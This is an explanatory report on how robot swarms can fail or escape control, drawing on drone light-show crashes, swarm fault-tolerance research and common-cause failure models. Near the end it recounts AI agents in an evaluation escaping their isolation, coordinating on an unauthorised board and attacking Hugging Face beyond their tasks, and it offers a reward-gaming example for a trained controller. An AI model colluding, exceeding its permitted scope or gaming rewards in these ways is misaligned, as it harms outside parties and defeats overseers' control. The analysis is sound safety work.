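By then the pilots had no good option. Recalling all the drones at once risked mass collisions, landing them would have put them in the harbour, and their motors were too weak to hold position. The pilots needed to act in the first minute, when a corner of the laptop screen showed a wind speed above the limit. A software update had added this display a few months earlier, but it gave no alarm and neither pilot knew it was there. Both told the ATSB that they would have ended the show if they had noticed it. The ATSB has recommended that the manufacturer add an alarm. It also found no sign that someone had faked the positioning signal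 or taken over the fleet. The positions on the laptop matched the camera footage, and the investigators could explain every command the drones received.

At least 11 aircraft crossed the geofence. A Newton that does this turns back automatically, and its motors shut down if it stays outside. An exclusion zone around the geofence is meant to contain any aircraft that fall. The operator's table required this zone to be 70 metres wide for aircraft at an altitude of about 120 metres, but the pilot had left between 47 and 54 metres. The ATSB calculated that the zone needed to be more than 100 metres wide in the wind the fleet met. Nobody was hurt, partly because the harbour was closed and partly through luck.

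Over the next few days, divers recovered 236 aircraft but not the other 191. Each was 36 centimetres square and had gone down in a harbour basin overlooked by cameras. A paid search still missed 45 per cent of them, so the grower can't expect to find a large share of lost robots the size of a bee.

### Where did the Sydney aircraft land?

On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off over Cockle Bay for Star-Bound, a show at the Vivid Sydney festival. The NSW Government had announced 22 performances over 11 nights (*Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay*). A harbour worker said everything looked normal until just after the first picture appeared, when drones on the southern side began dropping into the water and others followed. The ATSB (2026) reported 89 drones lost and no injuries in its notice of the investigation.

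Skymagic, the British company that ran the show, blamed a change in the radio frequency that the aircraft used during take-off. *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions* (Clarke, 2026) also quotes the company as saying some aircraft began failsafe landings because their positions were no longer accurate enough. The festival said the operators had cancelled the show under standard safety protocols, which suggests that much of the fleet could still receive a stop command. The other 900 or so aircraft don't appear among the losses.

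Skymagic's explanation is plausible. If its aircraft receive their positioning corrections by radio, as the Newton does, a disturbed link could make their position estimates uncertain by several metres. Landing would then be a sensible failsafe, because other aircraft would be close by.

But first explanations of such accidents can be wrong. Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* attributes the Melbourne losses to connection issues, ten months after the ATSB had attributed them to wind. The Melbourne drones did lose their connections, but only after the wind had overwhelmed them. The ATSB has filed the Sydney accident partly under data-link problems, but this does not confirm Skymagic's explanation, because the ATSB filed Melbourne under the same heading.

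Accounts also differ on where the aircraft came down. Skymagic told the press that all 89 landed in the water. A few days later, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (Cove, 2026) reported that 83 landed in the water and six on boardwalks and a bridge. The organisers said that, to their knowledge, none had landed outside the planned exclusion zone, and Skymagic maintained that spectators were never in danger. But one witness working at the harbour told reporters that the aircraft seemed to be well outside their flying zone and that one fell within metres of people he was with. Another witness working there saw aircraft hit the marina wharf and narrowly miss workers.

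These accounts may be compatible. A show has a flying area and a wider exclusion zone around it, so an aircraft can leave the flying area and still land inside the exclusion zone. However, the exclusion zone is supposed to keep people away from falling aircraft. If workers were within metres of the impacts, either they had permission to be in the zone, the zone was too small, or the organisers were mistaken about where the aircraft fell. A map of the impacts and the flight logs should settle this. The ATSB planned to review video and telemetry and expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026. Until it publishes its findings, the radio explanation rests only on the operator's account. The festival replaced its remaining drone shows with fireworks.

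Whatever the cause, the failsafe seems to have worked as Skymagic intended for at least some aircraft, and it may still have brought them down near people. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), argue that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and think far less about what an aircraft should do after one. They want autonomous aircraft to detect people, vehicles and buildings and then choose the least risky place to land. A Newton in its landing mode simply descends, and it cannot detect whether it is over a closed harbour, where that is a good rule, or over a boardwalk, where it is a poor one.

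### Aircraft that flew on

All four shows were over within minutes. Two accidents with single military aircraft give an idea of what more endurance would add.

On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators in Maryland lost their link to a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, a little over an hour into a test flight. It was programmed to return to base if this happened, but a software fault prevented it from doing so. It flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. After roughly half an hour, the operators restored the link from another control station and brought the helicopter back undamaged. It had enough fuel to stay up until they regained control, which the Melbourne crew had no real chance of doing when they turned their antennas towards the harbour.

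The US Army lost contact with a Shadow, a fixed-wing reconnaissance aircraft with a wingspan of about six metres, after launching it from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona on 31 January 2017. More than a week later, a hiker found it in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, about 1,000 kilometres away. A Shadow carries fuel for around nine hours, and flying that far would have used most of it.

A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres has an area of more than three million square kilometres, close to that of India. No search could cover such an area. A passer-by found the Shadow, which was far easier to spot than any insect-scale robot. Greater endurance gives the operators more time to repair a broken link. If they can't, it enlarges the area in which the aircraft may be lost.

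### Losses in groups

| Show | Aircraft flown | Lost or damaged | Share of fleet | What the pilots could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath, 2023 | 638 | 3 with broken arms | 0.5% | Stop and land the whole fleet |
| Melbourne, 2023 | 500 | 427 | 85% | Nothing with nearly 400 aircraft |
| Orlando, 2024 | 498 | About 48 | 10% | Command the rest, though pausing seemed riskier |
| Sydney, 2026 | About 1,000 | 89 | 9% | Stop the show, by the festival's account |

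If aircraft failed independently, a show would normally lose them one at a time. The Melbourne pilot had flown 32 training flights and shows and had never seen more than one critical autopilot error at once. That evening there were about ten, and nearly 400 aircraft were out of position at the same time. In each of the four cases, one cause affected many aircraft together: wind in Melbourne, a missing file in Orlando, a controller with a flat battery near Bath and, if Skymagic is right, a change in the radio environment in Sydney. Spare aircraft offer little protection against such causes. Collisions then added to the losses in at least two of the cases.

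Most of these causes were also ordinary. Someone forgot to send a file, left a controller switched on, or didn't know what a number on the screen meant. None of the investigators' reports blames an attacker or a machine that behaved in a new and surprising way.

In the published accounts, the aircraft came down because they collided, lost lift, landed automatically or finished the show, and none fell because its battery had run out. The fleets stayed close to their launch sites mainly because they came down early. Battery life limited how long they could stay airborne, but a light-show aircraft can still travel far in that time. A Newton can hover for about 26 minutes, and if it drifted at 10 metres per second for that long, it would travel nearly 16 kilometres, well beyond any exclusion zone.

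The people at risk were therefore those nearby. The one serious injury was to a child in the audience, and the reported near misses in Sydney involved people working at the harbour. In Melbourne, less than a minute after take-off, the pilot warned people nearby that aircraft might fall on them. Closing the harbour protected people better than any command the pilot sent.

We can't calculate an accident rate from these four shows, because they came to public notice for going badly and we have no count of all the shows flown. We also can't apply the injury in Orlando directly to the grower's orchard, since one Newton drone weighs as much as 7,250 of the imagined pollinators. Losing the pollinators would also be harder to investigate, because there might be no memory cards or footage to examine. Investigators in Orlando could read a memory card from each aircraft they recovered, and those in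 Melbourne had footage of lighted drones against a night sky.

The biggest difference between these fleets and a swarm is how a faulty machine affects the others. In a light show, a faulty aircraft affects the others only by colliding with them. In Orlando, roughly 450 aircraft flew the rest of the animation while dozens lay on the ground. In a swarm, a few faulty robots could change the course of hundreds that are working properly.

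## How can a swarm go wrong when most of its robots work?

A faulty robot can mislead the working robots that react to it. A swarm can also do something nobody wanted even when every robot works as designed.

### Three rules and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied small wheeled robots called e-pucks, which had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot followed three rules:

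- **Avoid.** If another robot is too close, turn away.
- **Approach.** If 2.5 seconds have passed since the last avoidance, turn towards the middle of the group, as estimated from the flashing infrared lights of nearby robots.
- **Follow the signal.** While the beacon is in view, keep slightly further away from other robots.

The robots move towards the beacon even though none of these rules directs them there. A robot's beacon sensor detects whether light is falling on it, but not where the light comes from. Robots at the front are lit and shade the ones behind them. A lit robot turns away from its neighbours sooner than a shaded one does, and since most of its neighbours are behind it, it tends to move forwards. The approach rule then makes the others follow. Ten robots moved towards the beacon this way at about 12 centimetres a minute.

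In the experiments, the group's main behaviour needed at least five e-puck robots. An engineer who tested one alone would find that its motors and sensors worked, but would see no sign of that behaviour.

The same gap affects unwanted behaviour. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) explains that engineers program each robot in a swarm individually but want a particular result from the whole, and often reach it by trial and error. Vega and Nowzari use the term weak emergence when the parts clearly produce the whole but it is unclear how. They discuss the view that the only way to learn what such a system will do is to run it. The grower could put one pollinator on a tray of blossom and confirm that it finds flowers and avoids walls, but that test couldn't show whether ten thousand would spread through the orchard or pile up along the fence.

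### Dead robots and half-dead ones

Bjerknes and Winfield then deliberately caused faults in robots within groups of ten. A robot that lost all power became an obstacle, and the others drove around it. The researchers expected that a robot with failed infrared sensors might wander off and get lost, though this was unlikely because each e-puck has eight of them. The worst fault was a motor failure that left the robot's lights flashing. Healthy robots still treated the stranded robot as part of the group, so the approach rule kept pulling them back to it, anchoring the group.

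They measured how long the rest of the group took to get clear of the failed robots:

| Failure in a group of ten | Mean time to get clear | Compared with no hindrance |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 s | 1.0 |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s | 1.2 |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s | 1.4 |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s | 2.7 |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s, in the 6 runs of 10 that succeeded | 3.9 |

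In the other four runs with two anchors, the group never reached the beacon. Even in the successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini had found the same pattern on paper for a different swarm, whose robots stay in radio contact and surround an object. They considered how each of six possible robot faults would affect five swarm behaviours. Half of the thirty combinations had no effect, six anchored the swarm, and the researchers rated the remaining nine as minor.

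Seven of those nine "minor" effects were robots lost and loose in the surroundings, mostly after a communications failure. That rating makes sense for judging whether the swarm will finish its job, but these effects are serious for containment, because a robot that is out of contact and still moving is what the grower fears.

Faults can also come and go. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes simulations of 200 robots holding a formation in which robots follow others above them in a hierarchy. With a low rate of intermittent faults and no protection, practically every robot was out of position within 25 seconds. A method for detecting and working around the faults largely solved the problem at that rate, but heavy bursts of faults could still overwhelm it. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) notes that many faults develop gradually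 and reports that repairing robots before they failed worked as well as or better than waiting for failure in almost every case tested. Nobody is likely to service ten thousand robotic pollinators individually, so worn ones would probably keep flying for as long as they could.

### Why a bigger swarm may be less reliable

A larger swarm has more spare robots, which ought to help. To find out whether it does, Bjerknes and Winfield treated the swarm as a k-out-of-N system, meaning one that works as long as at least k of its N parts work. The probability of that is

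R = Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = N, with p = e^(−t/M)

where:

- R is the reliability, the probability that at least k robots are still working after time t
- N is the number of robots in the swarm, and k the smallest number that can do the job
- i is the number still working, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N
- p is the probability that any one robot is still working after time t
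- M is the mean time before a robot fails.

They set M at eight hours, based on two years of failure records for 13 robots. According to the formula, a swarm of ten robots with k = 5 is dependable for about 100 minutes, after which its reliability falls rapidly.

This version assumes that failed robots simply drop out. To allow for anchors, Bjerknes and Winfield changed two inputs. They set k at nine tenths of N, because a group of ten always recovered from one anchor but not from two. They set t to the time the swarm needs to break free. That time is proportional to N, because a swarm's width increases with the square root of N and its speed falls by the same factor. Ten robots took a measured 879 seconds, or 87.9 seconds per robot.

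For ten robots, p = e^(−879/28,800), or about 0.970. The swarm copes if all ten keep working or if exactly nine do:

R = 0.970¹⁰ + 10 × 0.970⁹ × 0.030 ≈ 0.74 + 0.23 = 0.97

Repeating the calculation for larger swarms gives:

| Robots | Time to break free | Failures expected in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
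| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |

The swarm can tolerate losing a tenth of its robots, whatever its size. But a larger swarm takes longer to escape from a failed robot, so a larger share of its robots fails during the escape. That share reaches a tenth at about 35 robots. Above that size, the swarm would on average lose more robots than it can tolerate before it escaped from the first failed one.

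The estimate of k is the weakest part of this analysis, since it comes from groups of ten robots and may not hold for larger ones. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. If a swarm could tolerate losing a fifth of its robots, the crossover would move only from 35 robots to about 73. More durable robots help more. Bjerknes and Winfield found that with M raised from 8 hours to 24, a swarm could have 70 robots instead of 20 and still be 90 per cent reliable.

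The model also treats every failure as the worst kind and describes only one set of rules. Bjerknes and Winfield suspect that the problem is general, but point out that a single counterexample refutes the common assumption that swarms are robust by default. Their result supports that narrower claim, but it doesn't show that every large swarm would stall, and for some tasks the opposite seems to be true.

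*Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) reports simulations of robots covering an area, a task that each robot can do alone. At low failure rates, groups of 1,000 still outperformed a single robot that never failed. However, the failed robots stopped moving and had no further influence, so the result is little evidence about failed robots that hold the others back. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, notes that adding more robots can't solve the problems that partly failed ones cause.

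The grower's swarm would do both kinds of work. Any pollinator can visit a flower by itself, but keeping the group spread out and in the orchard depends on how the robots react to one another. A fault could therefore disrupt this coordination but leave pollination unaffected. If one pollinator in a thousand developed such a fault on a given day, about ten faulty robots would be in the air.

### Harm with no broken part

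Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, call harm deterministic if investigators can trace it to a cause such as a failed sensor or an overheated brake, and emergent if it arises from interactions while each robot may be working as designed. One of their examples of emergent harm is a deadlock among warehouse robots that each behave correctly. The anchored e-pucks fall somewhere in between, because one broken motor starts the trouble but healthy robots following their rules cause most of the delay.

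A purely emergent failure is harder to find, because no component is out of order. Engineers have to decide what the swarm as a whole must never do, and then check for that. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tried this with robots that fetch coats in a public cloakroom. The robots search at random for small platforms carrying the coats, lift them and take them to a delivery area. Two of the safety requirements were:

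- No robot may enter a marked red zone in front of the fire exit at any time, and no more than one may be in the amber zone around it.
- Fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time, where standing still means not having moved for more than ten seconds.

Neither requirement is about a faulty robot. A robot that pauses beside the fire exit is following its program correctly, because the program has no rule about fire exits.

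Abeywickrama and colleagues checked the fire-exit rule at four levels, using five robots in an arena 3.7 metres square. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and ten in a detailed one, fed the results into a mathematical model, and ran five trials with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. The swarm broke the rule at every level. A robot was in the red zone about 7 per cent of the time in the model based on the simple simulator, 23 per cent in the model based on the detailed one, and 37 per cent with real robots.

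Five real trials are too few to give a precise figure, but the trend is worrying because the simple simulator gave the best results. Even so, it revealed the problem early enough to change the design. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a radio beacon at the exit that the robots would keep away from. In the simulator, the robots also spent more time avoiding things than searching or carrying, which could leave a swarm busy but achieving nothing.

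A similar requirement for the orchard might be that no pollinator crosses the fence at any time.

### Taking robots away

Designers value swarms because they can survive the loss of some robots. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a neural network learns how strongly each robot should respond to goals, crowding and cues to change its role. Jin and colleagues disabled some of the simulated robots partway through three tasks, none of which depended on particular robots. Foraging robots kept carrying food to their nest, though more slowly. A circular formation lost its shape, then recovered it. A chain of robots relaying messages weakened but stayed connected.

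A rescue team would want a swarm that keeps working after losing some of its robots, but this also makes a misbehaving swarm harder to stop. There is no leader to remove. A swarm of ten e-pucks needs only five working robots to reach the beacon, so someone would have to remove six to stop it. Removing fewer might make matters worse, because smaller swarms move faster. By Bjerknes and Winfield's scaling rule, a swarm cut from forty robots to ten would travel twice as fast.

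When each robot works alone, no minimum number is needed for the work to continue. If the grower caught 99 per cent of the pollinators, a hundred would still be visiting flowers. A stop command that reached only some of the robots would have much the same effect as catching them, since the others could fly around the stopped ones, as the e-pucks drove around dead ones.

Winfield and colleagues suggested that a swarm might even tolerate members that work against it. If so, an operator might not be able to disrupt a swarm by sending in extra robots.

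Better protection against faults could make a swarm harder to stop. Bjerknes and Winfield argue that large swarms will need something like an immune system, in which robots detect faulty neighbours and isolate them. This might free a swarm from failed robots that hold it in place. But a robot that has obeyed a stop command may look faulty to neighbours that missed the command, and they could isolate it and carry on.

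The e-puck trials hint that influencing the robots that remain in a swarm may work better than removing some of them. Two motionless robots with working lights stopped the group for good in four runs out of ten, while two dead robots never did. Vega and Nowzari make a similar point about a sheepdog, which controls a whole flock through the way sheep react to it, but they had not yet seen an engineered swarm that works this way.

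### How much can engineers prove?

Some engineers reply that they can model emergent behaviour and set limits on it, like any other behaviour. Winfield and colleagues argued that a swarm should in principle be no harder to validate than any other complex system, and that simple robots make parts of the job easier. They also said that most of the necessary tools did not yet exist, though researchers have since built several.

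One of the main tools is model checking, in which a program examines every state that a model can reach and reports any route to a forbidden one. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of robots. Each robot in the cloakroom model can be in any of six states, such as searching or dropping off, so five robots have 7,776 (6⁵) possible combinations. For ten thousand robots, the number of combinations has 7,782 digits.

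Abeywickrama and colleagues avoided this by counting how many robots were in each state instead of following each one. Five robots then have only 252 combinations, although ten thousand would still have about 8 × 10¹⁷. The count doesn't record which robot is doing what. Researchers can check far fewer robots when they keep the model close to the robots' actual software. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which this kind of checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

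*Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) gives a procedure for proving that any number of robots following suitable local rules will never collide or separate and will eventually form the desired pattern. The proof applies to identical robots with a limited set of possible positions and moves, so it doesn't cover a robot with a dead motor or one that the wind is carrying over a fence.

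*Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives a procedure for deciding whether a swarm of any size has a given emergent property, within a particular class of models. *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), by the same authors, extends the approach to faulty robots. The engineer states a property, such as that the swarm stays together, and adds faults to some of the robots, for instance a stored value that sticks or flips. The procedure then determines whether the property holds for every swarm in which the proportion of faulty robots is below a chosen limit. It can also check whether a swarm that loses the property always regains it.

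This is close to what a regulator would want to know about the orchard. However, Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that checking swarms of every size is undecidable in general, so no procedure can answer correctly in all cases. They get their guarantees by restricting the kinds of system they consider. The problem is also undecidable when robots act partly at random, and the procedure Lomuscio and Pirovano offer in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* settles only some cases.

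Robots can also check their own safety as they fly. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested this outdoors with eight four-rotor drones. About twice a second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered. The ground station ordered all eight to the same point, as a faulty controller might, and none collided.

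They did so even though each drone received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. Phillips and colleagues call this loss dangerously high for any safety-critical system. They calculate that the onboard computer could handle nearly 4,000 drones, but that the radio network would fail with far fewer. The computer is about the size of a bank card and is far too heavy for an insect-scale robot.

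Outdoor tests like this are rare. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to swarms, and found that 8 per cent included any outdoor experiment and only 1 per cent used more than three aircraft. So although the strongest proofs cover any number of idealised robots, the outdoor evidence comes from small groups of real ones. Even a perfect collision check would not keep ten thousand pollinators inside the grower's fence, because they could cross it without colliding.

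## How can one cause disable or misdirect every robot at once?

If each of 1,000 show drones had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a flight, and no failure made another more likely, the operator would lose one drone per flight on average. The chance of losing 89, as happened in Sydney in May 2026, would be about 10⁻¹³⁸. Even if each drone had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, the chance of losing 89 would be about 10⁻⁵³, so something must have linked the failures. This calculation doesn't show what the link was. It might have been a radio fault that reached many drones at once, or drones knocking one another down.

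### The beta factor

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes many components fail. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital controls in nuclear power plants, divides such a failure into a cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever lets the cause affect several components. In Melbourne, the cause was the wind, and the coupling factor was that 500 identical aircraft with the same wind limit were flying in it. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the study of these failures because they can cancel the benefit of backups. For example, adding backup pumps helps little if the same flood can stop them all.

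The simplest model splits each component's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

λ = λ_ind + λ_shared, with β = λ_shared / λ

Here λ_ind is the rate at which that component fails alone, λ_shared is the rate of events that disable the whole group, and the beta factor, β, is the fraction of the total failure rate that is shared. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives typical β values of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. The robots in a swarm usually share all three.

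For the 1,000 drones, the model gives:

| β | Average losses per flight | Chance of losing all 1,000 in one flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1% | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 2,000 |

The average is the same in every row, so an operator who tracks only average losses learns nothing about β. For any β above zero, adding more drones hardly changes the last column.

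The failure that matters for containment is not responding to a recall. If each pollinator fails to respond to one recall in 1,000 and β is 10 per cent, the whole swarm fails to respond to one in 10,000. A single grower would probably never see this, but if a thousand growers each recalled a swarm every day, one of them would see it about every ten days. These rates are invented because nobody has measured them for any swarm.

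The model is also too crude for the light shows, which lost between 0.5 and 85 per cent of their aircraft. The binomial failure rate model instead assumes that a shared shock makes each component fail with some probability p. In this model, p would be about 0.09 for the Sydney show and 0.85 for Melbourne. Lagos and Ávila compared several models for systems of 30 components, setting each model so that when one component failed, any given other component had a 50 per cent chance of failing with it. The average number of components lost in the first failure still ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. The grower therefore could not work out how large a mass failure to expect by testing robots in pairs.

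### From a shared fault to a lost swarm

All the satellite positioning receivers in a swarm rely on the same faint signals. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a drone that lands when its satellite position becomes too imprecise and returns to base when its radio link is lost. Both rules are sensible, but one source of interference could trigger them together, and the drone can't return to base without knowing its position.

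Giacomossi and colleagues' design, which nobody has yet built or flown, has two navigation channels. Each should fail about once in 10,000 flight hours. They multiply the two rates to estimate that both channels would fail together once in 100 million hours, a tenth as often as their target allows. This estimate is correct only if the channels fail independently. If 5 per cent of failures were shared, both would fail together about once in 200,000 hours, 50 times as often as the target allows. The forced landing should prevent some of the resulting crashes if the drone detects the fault in time.

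The insect-scale robots of 2026 have no satellite receiver, so the grower's ten thousand robots would need some other shared reference to navigate by, perhaps a light above the charging trays. If the light failed, all of them could miss their trays on the same evening.

After losing the link, the pollinators would carry on, and the grower might not know how many could still receive commands. Bluth describes networks of millimetre-sized sensors that may receive signals without being able to reply. If the pollinators were like that, the grower could broadcast a stop command to ten thousand robots and would get no reply, whether all of them had obeyed or none had received it.

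A swarm can also split when its robots lose contact with one another. *LLM2Swarm* (Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz, 2024) describes an early attempt to run robot swarms with large language models, and warns that separated groups might no longer understand one another when they meet again.

A wrong command or boundary file can misdirect a whole swarm even when every robot works properly. If someone mistypes the third decimal place of a latitude by one, the boundary moves about 111 metres. Ten thousand robotic pollinators could then leave their orchard while calculating that they were still inside it. Comparing positions with each other wouldn't reveal the error, because they would all have the same file.

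Robots in a swarm can still detect some faults that they all share. In one simulation, Strobel and colleagues disabled every robot's wheels, and the robots detected a problem because their coordinates had stopped changing. Each robot compared its position with its own earlier positions, so the check worked even though all the others had the same fault. A pollinator might similarly detect the misplaced fence by checking it against the known position of its charging tray.

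A faulty software update is harder to undo. All copies of a program contain the same mistake from the start and fail together when conditions trigger it, whereas mechanical parts wear out at different times. For such a fault, β can be close to one. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew it in under 80 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. If an update disabled the pollinators' receivers, the grower could not send them a correction either, and technicians would have to catch the robots to repair them.

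A fault can also start in one robot and spread. If each affected pollinator passed it to one more every ten seconds, the number affected would double each time, and 14 doublings, or two minutes and twenty seconds, would be enough to reach all ten thousand. The real rate would depend on how readily the robots accepted one another's data. To stop such faults from reaching the flight controls, Giacomossi and colleagues treat all the swarm software as untrustworthy and put a separate hardware monitor between it and the controls. By their calculation, the monitor must catch more than 99.91 per cent of the faults that threaten flight.

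Failsafes can also make many robots fail at once, because the designer chooses one response in advance for all robots in all places. As with the light shows, a landing rule can bring drones down near people, and a mass return can make them collide. Giacomossi and colleagues rate a collision of several drones among the worst hazards they consider, and want fewer than one per billion flight hours.

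### Controllers that learn

Instead of writing a robot's rules themselves, engineers can train a neural network in simulation by rewarding it for good results, and then copy it into every robot. If they choose the wrong reward, every copy will have the same fault. For example, a supplier might reward simulated pollinators for the number of flower visits. The highest-scoring strategy could be to shuttle between two neighbouring blossoms, which would pollinate very little. A test in one tree would probably reveal this. A gap in the simulation would be much harder to spot. If the simulated orchard had nothing beyond its fence, training would not show whether the robots would stay inside when there were flowers outside. The mistake might come to light only when a neighbour's oilseed rape flowered and the robots left the orchard to visit it.

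Identical copies also weaken one of a swarm's main protections against error. Robots that are unreliable on their own can often reach a good answer by pooling their judgements. If 101 robots judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if all 101 run the same network and see the same unfamiliar object, they are likely to be right or wrong together, and the majority may be right no more often than a single robot.

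Language models are a less predictable kind of controller. In LLM2Swarm, a model can write the robots' program, or each robot can consult its own copy while it works. The demonstrations used simulated robots connected to GPT-4o, which ran on outside computers. Some robots had to judge whether a field contained more weeds or more crops. Their instructions also let them make their own ethical decisions and depart from the task if necessary. When the simulation included injured people, the robots reported them and asked for human help, although nobody had told them to look for casualties.

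That freedom was useful, but it makes loss of control harder to define, because a robot that abandons its task may be doing what its instructions allow. Strobel and colleagues say such a swarm isn't guaranteed to behave as intended, because a language model's responses are partly random. They add that engineers usually can't properly check a newly written program once the robots are at work. Language models have become far more capable since 2024, which should make mistakes rarer but does not rule them out.

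The hardware monitor proposed by Giacomossi and colleagues would limit what an unpredictable controller can do, which seems more promising than trying to predict everything a model might do. However, their three safety rules cover only the motors and battery, the positioning signal and the radio link, so a swarm could satisfy all three and still fly to the wrong orchard.

An insect-scale robot can't yet carry a language model. Strobel and colleagues ran a small one on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer that weighs tens of grams, and it produced 10 to 12 word fragments per second. A pollinator would have to use a model elsewhere by radio. If all ten thousand used the same one, a fault in either the model or the radio link could affect them all at once.

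Software agents have already acted together without permission on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 began communicating on an unauthorised message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent quickly took part, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

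Part of this applies to robots. The incident mainly involved one internal model, and agents that read the same messages mostly made the same choice. OpenAI had also relied on keeping agents separate, and that separation failed. But the incident doesn't show that identical copies always act alike, because most of the agents launched never used the board. Those that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task, so their circumstances mattered as well as their model.

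Very small robots have different physical limits from software agents. The agents' attack began about three days after the first message on the board, whereas the best battery-powered robot under a gram flies for about four minutes. Software agents can also reach distant computers almost instantly, while a robotic pollinator can reach only what it can fly or drift to. But software agents need somebody's computers to run on, and activity on the board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended. A robot that has flown out of range carries its own power supply, so shutting down a server would not stop it. It would also leave less evidence. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, while today's smallest programmable robot has about 500 bits of memory.

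### One person and ten thousand robots

Researchers in human-robot interaction estimate how many robots one person can supervise with a simple formula:

N = T_alone / T_attention + 1

T_alone is how long a robot can work safely without attention, and T_attention is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can manage 31 robots. To manage ten thousand at 20 seconds each, the grower would need robots that can work alone for more than 55 hours.

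Operators give one order to the whole swarm instead of directing each robot separately, so one mistaken order reaches every robot. Strobel and colleagues say it is still an open research question how an operator can work with a swarm without being overloaded. They suggest letting the operator ask the swarm for a summary in ordinary language. That would save time, but the operator would then depend on the swarm's language models to report their own faults.

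In Melbourne, about a minute passed between the first errors and an effective order to hold position. The grower could take longer than that just to learn that a robot was missing. Suppose every pollinator sent a short report every ten seconds and 60 per cent of the reports arrived, roughly the share of messages that got through between the drones tested by Phillips and colleagues. In each round, about 4,000 working robots would seem silent, so one missed report wouldn't show that a robot was missing. The chance that a working robot misses ten in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so waiting for ten missed reports would give roughly one false alarm across the swarm. That wait would take 100 seconds, during which a wind of 5 metres per second could carry a robot half a kilometre. Real radio losses tend to come in bursts, so the grower might have to wait longer still.

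If a single fault stopped all ten thousand robots from reporting, the grower would notice in the first round. But a misplaced fence might never show up on the screen, because every robot would keep reporting a position inside its assigned boundary.

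## What harm could an unarmed swarm do?

Suppose the misplaced fence sends all ten thousand pollinators over a village fete, and they all hit the same person at 2 metres per second. Together they deliver about 2 joules, roughly as much as a large apple falling a metre onto someone's head. An insect-scale robot hits with so little energy that any serious harm has to come from something else, such as the speed of a passing motorcycle, the contents of a battery or the place where the robots come to rest.

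### Impact

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

The 1.29-gram robot built by Hsiao and colleagues, flying at an assumed 2 metres per second, has a kinetic energy of ½ × 0.00129 × 2², or about 0.003 joules. If a vehicle runs into a robot, most of the impact speed comes from the vehicle.

| Collision | Mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
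| Imagined pollinator in flight | 0.1 g | 2 m/s | 0.0002 J |
| MIT robot in flight | 1.29 g | 2 m/s | 0.003 J |
| MIT robot falling, or carried by a breeze | 1.29 g | 5 m/s | 0.016 J |
| Motorcyclist meets MIT robot | 1.29 g | 30 m/s | 0.58 J |
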